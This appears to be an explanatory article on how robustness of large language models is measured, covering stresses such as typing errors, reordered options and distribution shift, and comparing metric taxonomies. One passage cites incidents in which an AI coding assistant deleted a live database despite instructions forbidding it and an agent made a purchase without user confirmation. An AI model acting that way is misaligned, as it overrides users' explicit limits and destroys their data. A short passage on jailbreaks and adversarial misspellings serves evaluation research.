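# Robustness metrics for large language models: performance, consistency, calibration, fairness and factuality

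## What a robustness metric consists of

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. The text a user gives it, including any instructions, examples and questions, is the prompt. Researchers usually judge a model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with known answers, and reporting its accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. A benchmark normally includes only one wording and layout of each question. But users misspell words, phrase the same request in different ways and bring material unlike anything on the test, and a few try to make the model misbehave. Robustness is how well a model holds up under such changes, and a robustness metric is a numerical measure of it.

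### One question under two conditions

Suppose an evaluator asks a model a multiple-choice question: "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey?" The correct answer is option B, 2 hours 35 minutes. The evaluator asks the question first as written (the clean condition) and then with typing errors (the stressed condition), as in "A trian leaves at 14:10 and arives at 16:45. How lnog is the journey?" If the model picks B and then C, its answer has changed from right to wrong. If it picks C both times, its answers are wrong but consistent. It might also pick B both times but report 95% confidence without the typing errors and 55% with them.

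The statement "the model is robust" leaves out both the measured property, which has to stay stable, and the stress, which is the change under which it has to stay stable. A model may be robust in the agreement between its answers but not in their correctness or in its confidence. Similarly, being robust to a few typing errors is little evidence of how the same model responds when the four options in a multiple-choice question are reordered.

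A model can do well on one property and worse on another. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 1,140 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and it answered 84.5% correctly. When they rotated the answer options through every position, the model did not always choose the same option on 22.5% of the questions. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 prompts full of artificial typing errors. Its score fell from 0.922 to 0.914 on AlpacaFarm, where a second language model compares each response with a reference response, and from 0.784 to 0.529 on IFEval, where a program checks whether the response meets every explicit instruction. The two benchmarks also contain different prompts, so the gap may not be due only to the property measured.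 Still, the AlpacaFarm result alone would suggest that typing errors barely affect GPT-5.2. Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness is "not a single context-free property of a model".

The choice of stress can change which of two models appears more robust. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) averaged results over six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost up to 9.3 points of accuracy to word-level changes such as typing errors and odd spacing, but at most 0.8 points to stray characters placed around the prompt. The much smaller Qwen 8B lost up to 8.5 points to the word-level changes and up to 16.5 to the stray characters.

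*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) takes the opposite view, that different kinds of change are largely equivalent and act as arbitrary noise. Part of its evidence is that no one kind is consistently the hardest. But that is compatible with the Brittlebench figures, where GPT-5 and Qwen have different weak spots, because an average over many models would hide both.

### Property, stress and comparison rule

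*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, offers a definition that covers all of these cases. It defines robustness as the relative stability of one thing, the robustness target, under specific interventions on another, the robustness modifier. Hardly anything is stable under every possible change, so the definition also needs a domain, the range of changes that count. It also needs a tolerance, the amount by which the target may move. A model that supports clinical decisions should have a much smaller tolerance than one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

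In symbols, the target T is robust to the modifier M if

$$d\big(T,\;T_{do(M=m)}\big)\le \alpha \quad\text{for every } m \text{ in the domain } D,$$

where d measures the distance between two states of the target and α is the tolerance. The expression do(M = m) comes from the theory of causation. It means that somebody sets M to the value m, as opposed to merely finding cases where M already has it.

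For a language model, the target is the measured property, and the modifier together with its domain is the stress. In the train example, the target could be correctness, the modifier could be spelling, and the domain could be up to four misspelled words per question. Because the wording is causal, the evaluator should change only the spelling. For this reason, Liu and colleagues kept the underlying question, the model's settings and the scoring procedure fixed across their conditions.

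Freiesleben and Grote's definition gives a yes-or-no result, so turning it into a metric requires a third part, a comparison rule that calculates one number from the clean and stressed results. The formula above implies a strict rule, because the inequality must hold for every m and a single bad case in the domain is enough to fail, however rare it is. Someone who mainly cares about ordinary users might prefer an average over the cases.

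Whether a metric subtracts or divides accuracy scores can change which model looks more robust. If one model falls from 80% accuracy to 72% and another from 40% to 33%, the first loses more points (8 versus 7), but the second loses a larger share of its original accuracy (17.5% versus 10%). Comparing totals can also miss changes that a question-by-question comparison would catch. If a stress turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed.

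Whatever the rule, the clean result has to be reported alongside the stressed one. A program that guesses at random among four options scores about 25% however many misspellings the questions contain, so its score is stable even though the program is useless. Freiesleben and Grote likewise treat decent performance under the original conditions as a precondition for asking about robustness.

Surveys of the field often define robustness more broadly. The working definition in *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) requires accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness to hold up under seven kinds of disturbance, from natural noise to adversarial manipulation. That makes 28 pairs of property and disturbance, each of which still needs a comparison rule. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the error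 on clean data, the error on altered data and the distance between the two into a single expression, evaluated at the most damaging alteration. The user sets two weights in this expression, and so still chooses which property to emphasize.

### The main kinds of stress

Paraphrase and formatting changes alter how a prompt reads or looks. A paraphrase might turn the train question into "How much time does a train take if it sets off at 14:10 and gets in at 16:45?", while a formatting change might put the original words in a bulleted list. *AgentDiff* (2026) uses five such operations: rewriting the sentence, swapping a few common words for synonyms, reordering the statements, changing the layout and inserting an irrelevant sentence. Romanou and colleagues also pad the prompt with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end, a change that human readers would barely notice.

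The rate of typing errors matters as much as their kind, so a metric's description is incomplete without it. The usual generators insert, delete, replace or transpose letters at a rate the evaluator sets. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapping letters at a low rate lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.90 to 0.70 on 100 school mathematics problems, even though the model was reasoning step by step. Liu and colleagues used three rates and describe the highest, which produced the IFEval result above, as a severe test that doesn't represent everyday typing.

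Reordering answer options leaves the question's wording unchanged. The correct duration might move from B to C, for example, so the evaluator matches the model's letter to its option before comparing answers. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, but Hanna and Feng used only the four rotations, which need far fewer runs and still put the right answer in each position once.

Repeated sampling runs the same prompt more than once. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. The sampling temperature controls how much chance matters. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. The random seed is the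 number that starts the sequence of draws, so reusing it should reproduce them. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied the seed while testing when the model Llama 3.1 8B refuses a request. A single run agreed with the combined result of five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the output of commercial services still varies at temperature 0, which in theory removes all variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains the main cause. The server processes a prompt in a batch with other users' prompts. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so rounding makes the sums slightly different. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the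 answer may then differ too.

According to *M-GATE* (2026), accuracy can vary by a few points between repeated runs at nominally fixed settings, most of all for models that write out long reasoning. Some models do not let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes this for GPT-5, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7.

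An evaluator therefore needs repeated clean runs before attributing a small drop to a stress. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their estimate of how much variation comes from the prompt as an upper bound.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is given and the data it was trained or first tested on. Freiesleben and Grote cite an image system that had matched certified specialists at grading diabetic eye disease. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. For text, Kumar and Mishra list unfamiliar subjects, unusual styles and mixed languages as examples. Evaluators often have only an old test and a new one, with no pairs of prompts to compare. Part of any gap in scores may then come from harder questions in the new test, so it is worth building one that matches the old test in difficulty.

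A deliberate attack differs from random noise in how somebody chooses the change. Random misspellings of the train question show roughly what a careless typist would get. An attacker tries many misspellings and keeps the one that makes the model fail, so the same edit can be noise in one test and an attack in another. Kumar and Mishra separate white-box attacks, which use the model's internal parameters, from black-box attacks, which use only its inputs and outputs. The attacker may want a wrong answer or harmful content that the model's safety training should block. Prompts written to get such harmful content are called jailbreaks. Any result depends on how hard the attacker tried, so withstanding a weak attack is little evidence of robustness.

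### Checking that the meaning survives

Most tests that use paraphrases, typing errors or new layouts rely on the right answer staying the same. If the change alters the right answer, the metric penalises a model for reading correctly. Suppose a question asks how long a journey takes, and a typing error turns 16:45 into 16:54. The right answer is now 2 hours 44 minutes, but a model that gives it is marked wrong.

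Some flawed paraphrases are harder to spot. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives an example from a question about which two terms describe the weather. The paraphrase changed the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The content is the same, but both annotators objected that the option no longer gave the two terms the question required.

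Written criteria help in judging whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers rejected a paraphrase if it flipped a negation, changed a number or a name, reversed a comparison or swapped subject and object, but not for differences in wording or style alone. Software can check some of these criteria. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) accepts a reworded mathematics problem only if it contains exactly the same numbers as the original, and otherwise generates another. Such a check would catch a changed number such as 16:54, but not a sentence that swaps Anna's and Ben's ages.

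How many altered prompts pass depends heavily on the standard:

| Source | Who judged | What had to survive | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | A language model, compared with three experts on a subset | The correct answer and the information needed to reach it | 99.8% of 2,400 word-level changes |
| Liu and colleagues | Two people, with a third to settle disagreements | The overall meaning and the key information | 88.3%, 76.7% and 63.3% as typing errors increased |

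The rows also differ in their prompts and in the software that made the errors, so they do not show that one team's alterations were better. In all five of Romanou and colleagues' failures, the errors damaged words or symbols that carried the logic, as when a split broke up "greater than". In Liu and colleagues' sample, which came from only 45 source prompts, more than a third of the prompts had lost part of the task at the highest error rate. The IFEval drop from 0.784 to 0.529 therefore reflects both the model's sensitivity and damage to the questions, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

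A high pass rate on a check for preserved meaning can also mean that the prompts hardly changed. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for generating altered prompts, therefore pairs a language model's judgment of whether the meaning was preserved with a count of how much of the text changed. Formatting changes preserved the meaning in every case, and word-level changes did so in 74% of cases. The check also exposed two defects in the tool.

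Difficulty is harder to control than meaning. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) validates its paraphrases so that a change in score will reflect the model and not a change in the question's difficulty. But a paraphrase can keep the question's exact meaning and still be easier to answer. Romanou and colleagues found that some models did better on paraphrases than on the originals. One explanation they consider is that a language model wrote the paraphrases, in the standardised prose that such models handle well.

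## How the metrics are grouped into categories

Properties, stresses and comparison rules combine into too many metrics to report individually, so surveys group them into categories. Kumar and Mishra list twenty entries in seven categories and name the aspect of robustness, or "dimension", that they take each one to measure. In their table, "out-of-distribution" describes data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the given source.

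| Category | Metric | What it reports | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance degradation | Accuracy drop, F1 drop | Fall in accuracy, or in F1 (a score that penalises both missed answers and false alarms), on challenging data | General robustness |
| | Attack success rate | Share of attacks that succeed | Adversarial resilience, safety |
| | Compliance rate, refusal rate | How often the model produces harmful content or declines to answer | Safety, alignment |
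| Out-of-distribution performance | Out-of-distribution accuracy or F1 | Score on shifted data | Out-of-distribution generalization |
| | In- versus out-of-distribution gap | Difference between scores on familiar and shifted data | Out-of-distribution generalization |
| | Out-of-distribution detection | How well the model tells unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones | Out-of-distribution awareness |
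| Consistency | Semantic consistency | Whether the answer keeps its meaning when the prompt changes slightly | Prompt robustness, reliability |
| | Consistency rate | Share of matching answers across prompts or random seeds | Prompt robustness, sampling stability |
| | Response consistency | How often the most common claim appears across paraphrases | Prompt robustness |
| | Consistency score from a judge model | Whether a second language model finds repeated answers compatible | Sampling stability, reliability |
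| Calibration | Expected calibration error | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Confidence reliability |
| | Expected calibration error under distribution shift | The same gap on shifted data | Out-of-distribution generalization |
| Fairness under stress | Bias metrics, such as those of the FLEX benchmark | Fairness when prompts encourage bias | Fairness robustness |
| Task-specific | Code robustness checks | Whether generated code is correct and secure | Code generation robustness |
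| | Reasoning accuracy, for example on ReClor-plus | Accuracy on logic questions with an altered structure | Reasoning robustness |
| Hallucination and factuality | FactScore, factual contradiction rate | Result of checking generated facts against a trusted source | Factuality, faithfulness |
| | FEWL | Agreement with other language models, weighted by their estimated expertise | Factuality, without reference answers |
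| | SelfCheckGPT, MetaQA | Agreement among repeated samples, or among answers to altered prompts | Factuality and consistency, without reference answers |
| | Faithfulness metrics | Agreement between an answer and its source document | Faithfulness to source |
| | Hallucination rate increase | Rise in the hallucination rate under stress | Factuality robustness under stress |

### What the table is for

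Kumar and Mishra see three uses for the table: diagnosing a model's weaknesses, deciding what to improve first, and giving researchers common standards for comparison. Diagnosis is the most convincing. A consistency metric, for example, detects Claude Haiku 4.5's sensitivity to the order of answer options, which its accuracy alone does not show.

The table does not contain enough information for a developer to decide what to improve first. Suppose typing errors lower a model's accuracy by five points, while an unfamiliar subject doubles its calibration error. The table does not show how often either failure occurs or how much harm it does, so the developer has to get that information from the application. The table is also incomplete as a standard because it does not specify the dataset or the kind and strength of the stress. Two laboratories could both report a ten-point drop in accuracy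 after very different tests.

Part of the case for paying attention to these metrics is Kumar and Mishra's claim that "the majority of production failures stem from overlooked robustness factors" rather than plain inaccuracy. They attribute this to their own analysis but give no count of failures, sample of incidents or citation. To support the claim, someone would have to collect failures from deployed systems and assign a cause to each.

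Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite three incidents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*: Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These cases show that a system can do well in internal tests and fail badly in use. But three cases are too few to establish what most failures have in common, and the chatbot's advice may simply have been inaccurate.

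### Other ways of sorting

Zhang and colleagues group research on robustness by how the input has changed. Adversarial robustness covers altered prompts, and out-of-distribution robustness covers unfamiliar data and tasks. They define adversarial robustness by intentional manipulation, but also include accidental spelling mistakes in it. They put hallucination under out-of-distribution robustness because they reason that models make things up when a question falls outside what they learned. That is at best part of the explanation. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Kumar and Mishra describe, tests models with questions about common misconceptions, which a model may repeat because they appear so often in its training data.

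Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, organize evaluation by scenario and metric. Their benchmark, HELM, crosses 16 scenarios with seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. A scenario combines a task, a subject domain and a language, such as summarizing news articles in English. To choose the metrics, they collected 32 desirable qualities from the topic lists of AI conferences, then dropped any that required access to a model's internals or knowledge of how people had built it or would use it. They left out privacy, for instance, for this practical reason and not because it matters less.

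Pairing each scenario with each metric gives 112 combinations, of which Liang and colleagues measured 98. Eight of the missing pairs are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice tests, where the model writes no text to examine. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on two news-summarization datasets. Robustness and fairness were left out because it was hard to specify how the ideal summary should change when the article does.

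HELM's seven metrics overlap, though. Its robustness score and one of its fairness scores both measure accuracy on altered text. For robustness, the text contains misspellings and similar changes, and HELM counts the worst result for each question. For fairness, software rewrites the text in African American English or swaps words that indicate race or gender. Because robustness is a separate metric, HELM has no category for calibration on misspelled text. Liang and colleagues also leave out distribution shift, because measuring it requires information about a model's training data, and deliberate attacks, because testing them requires too many queries.

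Rabanser and colleagues study agents, which are language models that act through tools such as databases and booking systems. They group twelve metrics into four dimensions borrowed from the engineering of aircraft, nuclear plants and cars: consistency (whether the agent behaves the same way on every run), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do). The metrics do not cover deliberate attacks.

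"Consistency" here is narrower than in Kumar and Mishra's table because it covers only repeated runs under identical conditions, while reworded instructions fall under robustness. But it also includes things a question-answering test would not measure, such as whether the agent takes the same steps and costs the same amount each time.

In *From Performance to Purpose*, Levinson and Feldman (2026) ask what makes a model useful to an organization, and robustness to rewording is a small part of their answer. Their domains are performance, interaction, operations and governance. Stability is half of the performance domain, and its three components are robustness to rewording, reproducibility and confidence. They place hallucination under accuracy and resistance to jailbreaks under governance. Fairness has no component of its own because they regard bias as affecting every domain. Their operations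 domain also covers many people using the model at once, a stress missing from Kumar and Mishra's table.

A 2023 taxonomy by Yang Liu and co-authors defines robustness more narrowly. According to the summary in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026), it limits robustness to resilience against attacks and distribution shifts, places hallucination, inconsistency and miscalibration under reliability, and treats fairness as a separate category. By this definition, four of Kumar and Mishra's seven categories fall outside robustness.

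The same failure therefore ends up in quite different places:

| Source | What it sorts by | Reworded or misspelled prompts | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Mishra | No single principle | Performance degradation or consistency | Hallucination and factuality |
| Zhang and colleagues | How the input changed | Adversarial robustness | Out-of-distribution robustness |
| Liang and colleagues | Test scenario and desired quality | Robustness | Accuracy, in scenarios such as TruthfulQA |
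| Rabanser and colleagues | Questions from safety engineering | Robustness | No separate category |
| Levinson and Feldman | What makes a model useful | Stability | Task validity |

### Checking categories against data

All of these groupings are based on their authors' judgment. Psychologists can check such groupings against data with multi-trait multi-method analysis, in which they measure each of several traits with several methods and compare the correlations. Measures of the same trait should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should correlate less (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates convergent validity with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should also score above average on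 the other.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes grouping eight metrics for language models under three traits: how unstable a model's answers are, how close they are to a reference position, and how wide a range of views they cover. A ninth metric measures the stability of the judge that scores the answers. The methods are ways of changing the prompt, such as paraphrasing or translating it. If a model's answers change a lot when the prompt is translated but hardly at all when it is paraphrased, the instability comes from the change of language and is not a general trait of the model.

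The proposal is hard to apply to robustness as it stands. Its table lists no method under more than one trait. To separate the trait from the method, researchers would need correlations from using the same method on different traits, such as using paraphrase to measure both instability and coverage. Sakhawat and colleagues also exclude logic, arithmetic and code, where a single changed character can reverse the meaning of an answer, but many robustness tests use such problems. Finally, robustness metrics measure the effect of a prompt's wording, which multi-trait multi-method analysis treats as contamination to remove from the score.

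*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the full analysis to a different subject, the personalities of simulated users. It covers six personality facets and three methods, with 360 tests. Two methods of measuring the same facet had a clear positive correlation in 99% of the tests, but that correlation was also higher than those between different facets in only 68%. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test. For creative imagination, the correlation between methods was higher than its correlations with other facets measured by the same method in only 18% of tests, which suggests that part of its score came from the method.

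A category of robustness metrics could sound sensible and still fail in the same way. Testing Kumar and Mishra's seven categories would require at least two methods per category and enough models to calculate correlations, but their fairness category has only one entry.

### Where the seven categories overlap

The categories are named inconsistently. Consistency, calibration, fairness and factuality are properties, while performance degradation combines a property with a comparison rule. Out-of-distribution performance specifies a stress, and "task-specific" refers to a field of use. Since a metric involves a property, a stress and usually a field of use, it can belong to several categories at once.

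Kumar and Mishra put calibration error on shifted data under calibration, but they give its dimension as out-of-distribution generalization. If a model reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 88% right on an old test but 70% on a new one, its calibration error grows from 2 points to 20.

SelfCheckGPT compares several of a model's answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination. It measures consistency to detect false statements, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would appear factual. The consistency score from a judge model works in a similar way, and Kumar and Mishra describe it under both consistency and hallucination.

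Some metrics overlap, which could lead an evaluator to count one result twice. The gap between in- and out-of-distribution performance is an accuracy drop in which the stress is distribution shift, and Kumar and Mishra's example of an accuracy drop is a 20% fall on an out-of-distribution dataset. Tests that shuffle answer options also appear in two categories. ReClor-plus, which shuffles the options of logic questions, is listed as task-specific, and SCORE, an evaluation framework that does the same for other multiple-choice tests, is listed under consistency.

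Kumar and Mishra also have a separate list of robustness dimensions, but it does not settle how to group the metrics. They say there are eight dimensions but describe only seven: attacks, out-of-distribution data, prompt variations, noisy input, consistency, fairness and task-specific robustness. The first four are stresses applied to a model. The list omits calibration and puts hallucination under consistency.

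### A grid of property against stress

Sorting the metrics separately by property and by stress removes most of the overlap. The grid below shows twelve metrics from the sources above, arranged by measured property (rows) and stress (columns). A dash marks an empty cell.

| | Repeated runs | Changed wording or layout | Distribution shift | Deliberate attack | Tool faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
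| **Task performance** | Range of accuracy over random seeds | Worst-case accuracy from Liang and colleagues | In- versus out-of-distribution gap | Attack success rate | Fault robustness from Rabanser and colleagues |
| **Agreement between answers** | Outcome consistency from Rabanser and colleagues; SelfCheckGPT | Response consistency | – | – | – |
| **Confidence** | – | – | Calibration error on shifted data | – | – |
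| **Gap between groups** | – | Dialect test from Liang and colleagues | – | Difference in attack success rate between groups | – |
| **Factuality** | – | Hallucination rate increase | Hallucination rate increase | Hallucination rate increase | – |

Twelve of the 25 cells are empty because none of these twelve metrics belongs there, though other researchers may well have measured those combinations. The cell for agreement between an old test and a new one is empty partly by definition, because agreement requires two answers to equivalent requests and the two tests usually have no matching questions. An evaluator could still ask each question several times and compare the level of agreement on the old test with that on the new one.

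Most of the other empty cells would be easy to fill. Confidence has only one metric. A first metric for changed wording could compare a model's confidence on the train question with and without typing errors. Confidence under attack matters wherever a system sends its uncertain answers to a person for review, because if an attack leaves the model wrong but confident, no one will review the answer. For tool faults, only task performance has a metric, but an airline could test fairness by checking whether its booking agent recovers from a timeout as often for customers who write in Spanish as for those who write in English.

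The grid also makes vague metric names more precise. Hallucination rate increase occupies three cells because Kumar and Mishra define it for added noise, unfamiliar context and attacks, so a reported increase of five points is hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the stress. The grid no longer needs a "task-specific" category, since accuracy on ReClor-plus becomes task performance under changed wording or layout. The field of use becomes a third axis, like HELM's scenarios, so an evaluator could fill in one grid for medical questions and another for computer code.

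Two metrics in the same cell can still make the same model look more or less robust, because the grid leaves out the comparison rule. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each of two rewordings makes it miss a different four of those 80. The worst-case rule from Liang and colleagues gives 72%, because it counts a question only if the model gets both reworded versions right. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy after rewording (76%) by accuracy on the original questions (80%), which gives 95%.

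Several entries in the original list don't fit in any cell. Out-of-distribution detection measures whether a model recognizes unfamiliar input, so the shift is what the model should detect, not a condition under which something else should stay stable. Code robustness checks test whether a generated program validates its inputs and handles errors. They measure the robustness of the program rather than the model, which could consistently produce fragile programs. Refusal rates would need an extra row for safe behaviour.

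HELM's contrast sets do not fit either. They contain edits that change the right answer, for example by turning a negative film review into a positive one, so a model that keeps its answer fails.

The simpler list keeps most of these entries and makes metrics easier to find. Somebody who wants to measure hallucination finds five entries together, including FactScore, which works on ordinary prompts and becomes a robustness metric only when an evaluator repeats it under stress. Only three of the list's twenty entries are differences between a clean score and a stressed one: accuracy drop, the in- versus out-of-distribution gap and hallucination rate increase. The list also matches how evaluators divide the work in practice, since checking facts against a source takes much the same tools whether the prompt contains typing errors or an attack.

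## Loss of performance under stress

If $A_0$ is a model's clean accuracy and $A_s$ its stressed accuracy, three common comparison rules for lost performance are

$$\text{absolute drop}=A_0-A_s,\qquad \text{relative drop}=\frac{A_0-A_s}{A_0},\qquad \text{retention ratio}=\frac{A_s}{A_0}.$$

Suppose an evaluator tests two models with and without typing errors:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
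| Clean accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Stressed accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 10 points |
| Relative drop | 25% | 20% |
| Retention ratio | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Model B loses less by all three rules, but model A answers more questions correctly in both conditions. A is therefore the better choice whether or not the prompts contain typos. The drop is more useful for other decisions, such as whether to run a spelling corrector on prompts before A receives them, which could recover up to 20 points.

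Absolute and relative drops can also rank models differently in real results. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), typing errors in the descriptions of short Python tasks lowered the score of CodeGen-16B-mono, an older model, by 12.7 points and that of GPT-J by 7.6 points. The relative drop was larger for GPT-J, which lost 57% of its original score, compared with 31% for CodeGen-16B-mono.

A retention ratio exceeds 1 when a model does better under stress, as some models do on paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues clamp the ratio at 1:

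$$R=\min\left(\frac{A_s}{A_0},\,1\right).$$

An agent that goes from 50% to 55% therefore scores 1, not 1.1. The clamp stops a gain under one stress from cancelling a loss under another. For example, ratios of 1.1 and 0.9 average to 0.95 with the clamp and 1 without it. But the clamp also biases the average downward. If a stress has no real effect on an agent, the agent's ratio will be a little above 1 in some tests and a little below in others, and clamping removes only the gains. Publishing the unclamped ratio as well is safer.

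### Worst-case accuracy

An average drop can hide how many questions a model gets right only in some wordings. HELM's worst-case accuracy, which requires a right answer to every variant of a question, avoids this problem:

$$A_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{v\in V_i} c_{i,v},$$

where N is the number of questions, $V_i$ is the set of variants of question i, and $c_{i,v}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

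*The Wording Effect* (2026) compares worst-case accuracy with best-case accuracy, which counts a question if the model gets at least one variant right. Across eight models and three benchmarks, the gap averaged 74.7 points. GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4 scored above 93% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but below 40% in the worst case.

These numbers depend heavily on how many variants are tested. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each variant correctly and its mistakes are independent, its worst-case accuracy is about 90% with two variants and 36% with twenty, while its average accuracy stays at 95%. Real mistakes tend to cluster on hard questions, which slows the fall, but adding a variant can never raise the worst-case score. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same number and kinds of variants. A comparison with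 the original wording also requires running it as many times as there are variants.

*The Wording Effect* also reports that the better a model does on the original wording, the more its losses from rewording outweigh its gains (a correlation of 0.98). This is partly arithmetic, because a model that gets 95 of 100 questions right can lose up to 95 correct answers but gain at most five.

Romanou and colleagues take the worst case over whole tests instead of single questions. They calculate accuracy separately for each change in a group, such as word-level changes, and report the largest drop. This is less strict, because a model can fail on different questions under each change without its average accuracy falling very far under any one change.

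### Comparing stressed accuracy with what clean accuracy predicts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) study models that label photographs and propose a way to separate a model's robustness from its general ability. In one of their examples, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the shifted photographs, but its lead shrinks from ten points to one.

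To work out what to expect, they plotted standard against shifted accuracy for 78 ordinary image models and fitted a trend. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with standard accuracy x, the effective robustness of a model f is

$$\rho(f)=A_s(f)-\beta\big(A_0(f)\big).$$

A model scores zero if its accuracy on shifted data matches what the trend predicts from its clean accuracy, and above zero if its accuracy is higher than predicted. The trend was fitted on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p/(1−p)) and so stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard ImageNet test set, clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly.

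The effective robustness of models A and B depends on the trend across other models. Suppose the trend predicts a stressed accuracy of 66% for A, based on its clean accuracy of 80%, and 33% for B, based on its clean accuracy of 50%. A's effective robustness is then −6 points and B's is +7. If the trend is flatter and predicts 56% and 43%, A has +4 and B has −3. Effective robustness therefore corrects for the different starting points, but it can favour a different model than the drop in accuracy does. In both cases, A still gets more questions right.

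A model's effective robustness can rise even when its accuracy under stress falls. Taori and colleagues found this with image models trained to resist tiny deliberate changes. On a test made from video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but for one common design, the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points. They call the change in accuracy under stress that the training causes relative robustness, and they recommend that a method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

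A suitable trend is harder to find for language models. The 78 image models were all trained on the same dataset, without any special robustness training. Commercial language models differ in their data and training methods, which their developers often keep secret, so it is unclear which of them should define normal behaviour. Each kind of stress also needs its own trend, which requires results from many models.

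### Results on current models

Among current models, the one with the best clean score can be the worst under stress. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, turned 620 science problems into conversations of 3 to 13 turns. They ran each conversation clean and again with a planted fault, and counted a task as solved only if both the final answer and the reasoning were right. These are their results when the fault was a false scientific premise:

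| Model | Clean | Stressed | Absolute drop | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 96.4% | 65.4% | 31.1 points | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.8% | 73.5% | 21.3 points | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 72.2% | 16.9 points | 0.81 |

The larger drop changes which model is the better choice here, unlike with models A and B. If many of the questions a laboratory receives contain false premises, GPT-5.5 would solve more of the questions than GPT-5.6.

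The loss depended strongly on the type of fault. Over eight models, accuracy fell by an average of 9.4 points for faults in the problem statement, such as changed units, 21.7 points for faults in the evidence, and 50.7 points for faults in the reasoning, such as a suggestion to use the wrong method. The graders may have marked some correct reasoning as wrong, because several of the faults change the data or remove a necessary condition while the graders still expect the original answer. Lyu and colleagues also found that faulty evidence reduced the share of turns that moved the task forward by only 1.2 points, so a user watching the conversation might not notice the problem.

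Surface changes can do much less damage. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French questions with typing errors and similar edits. At the higher intensity, accuracy fell by 0.63 to 1.79 points overall. Typing errors alone lowered it by 0.89 to 4.02 points, so the overall figure understates the effect of the most harmful edit.

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports larger losses from random changes of wording, but as relative drops: 6.87% for GPT-5-nano, 22.30% for a Gemini model and 35.68% for the small Gemma-2-2B. The French figures are in percentage points, so comparing the two sets directly would exaggerate the difference. For example, a 22.30% relative drop from a clean accuracy of 60% would be about 13 points.

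Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most scored close to the maximum retention ratio when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but their scores varied widely when the instructions were merely reworded. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive. It is possibly because a failed tool usually returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, whereas nothing alerts it to a misread instruction. The tool failures may also have been too mild to separate the models, since the chance of a fault was 20%.

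### Familiar and shifted data

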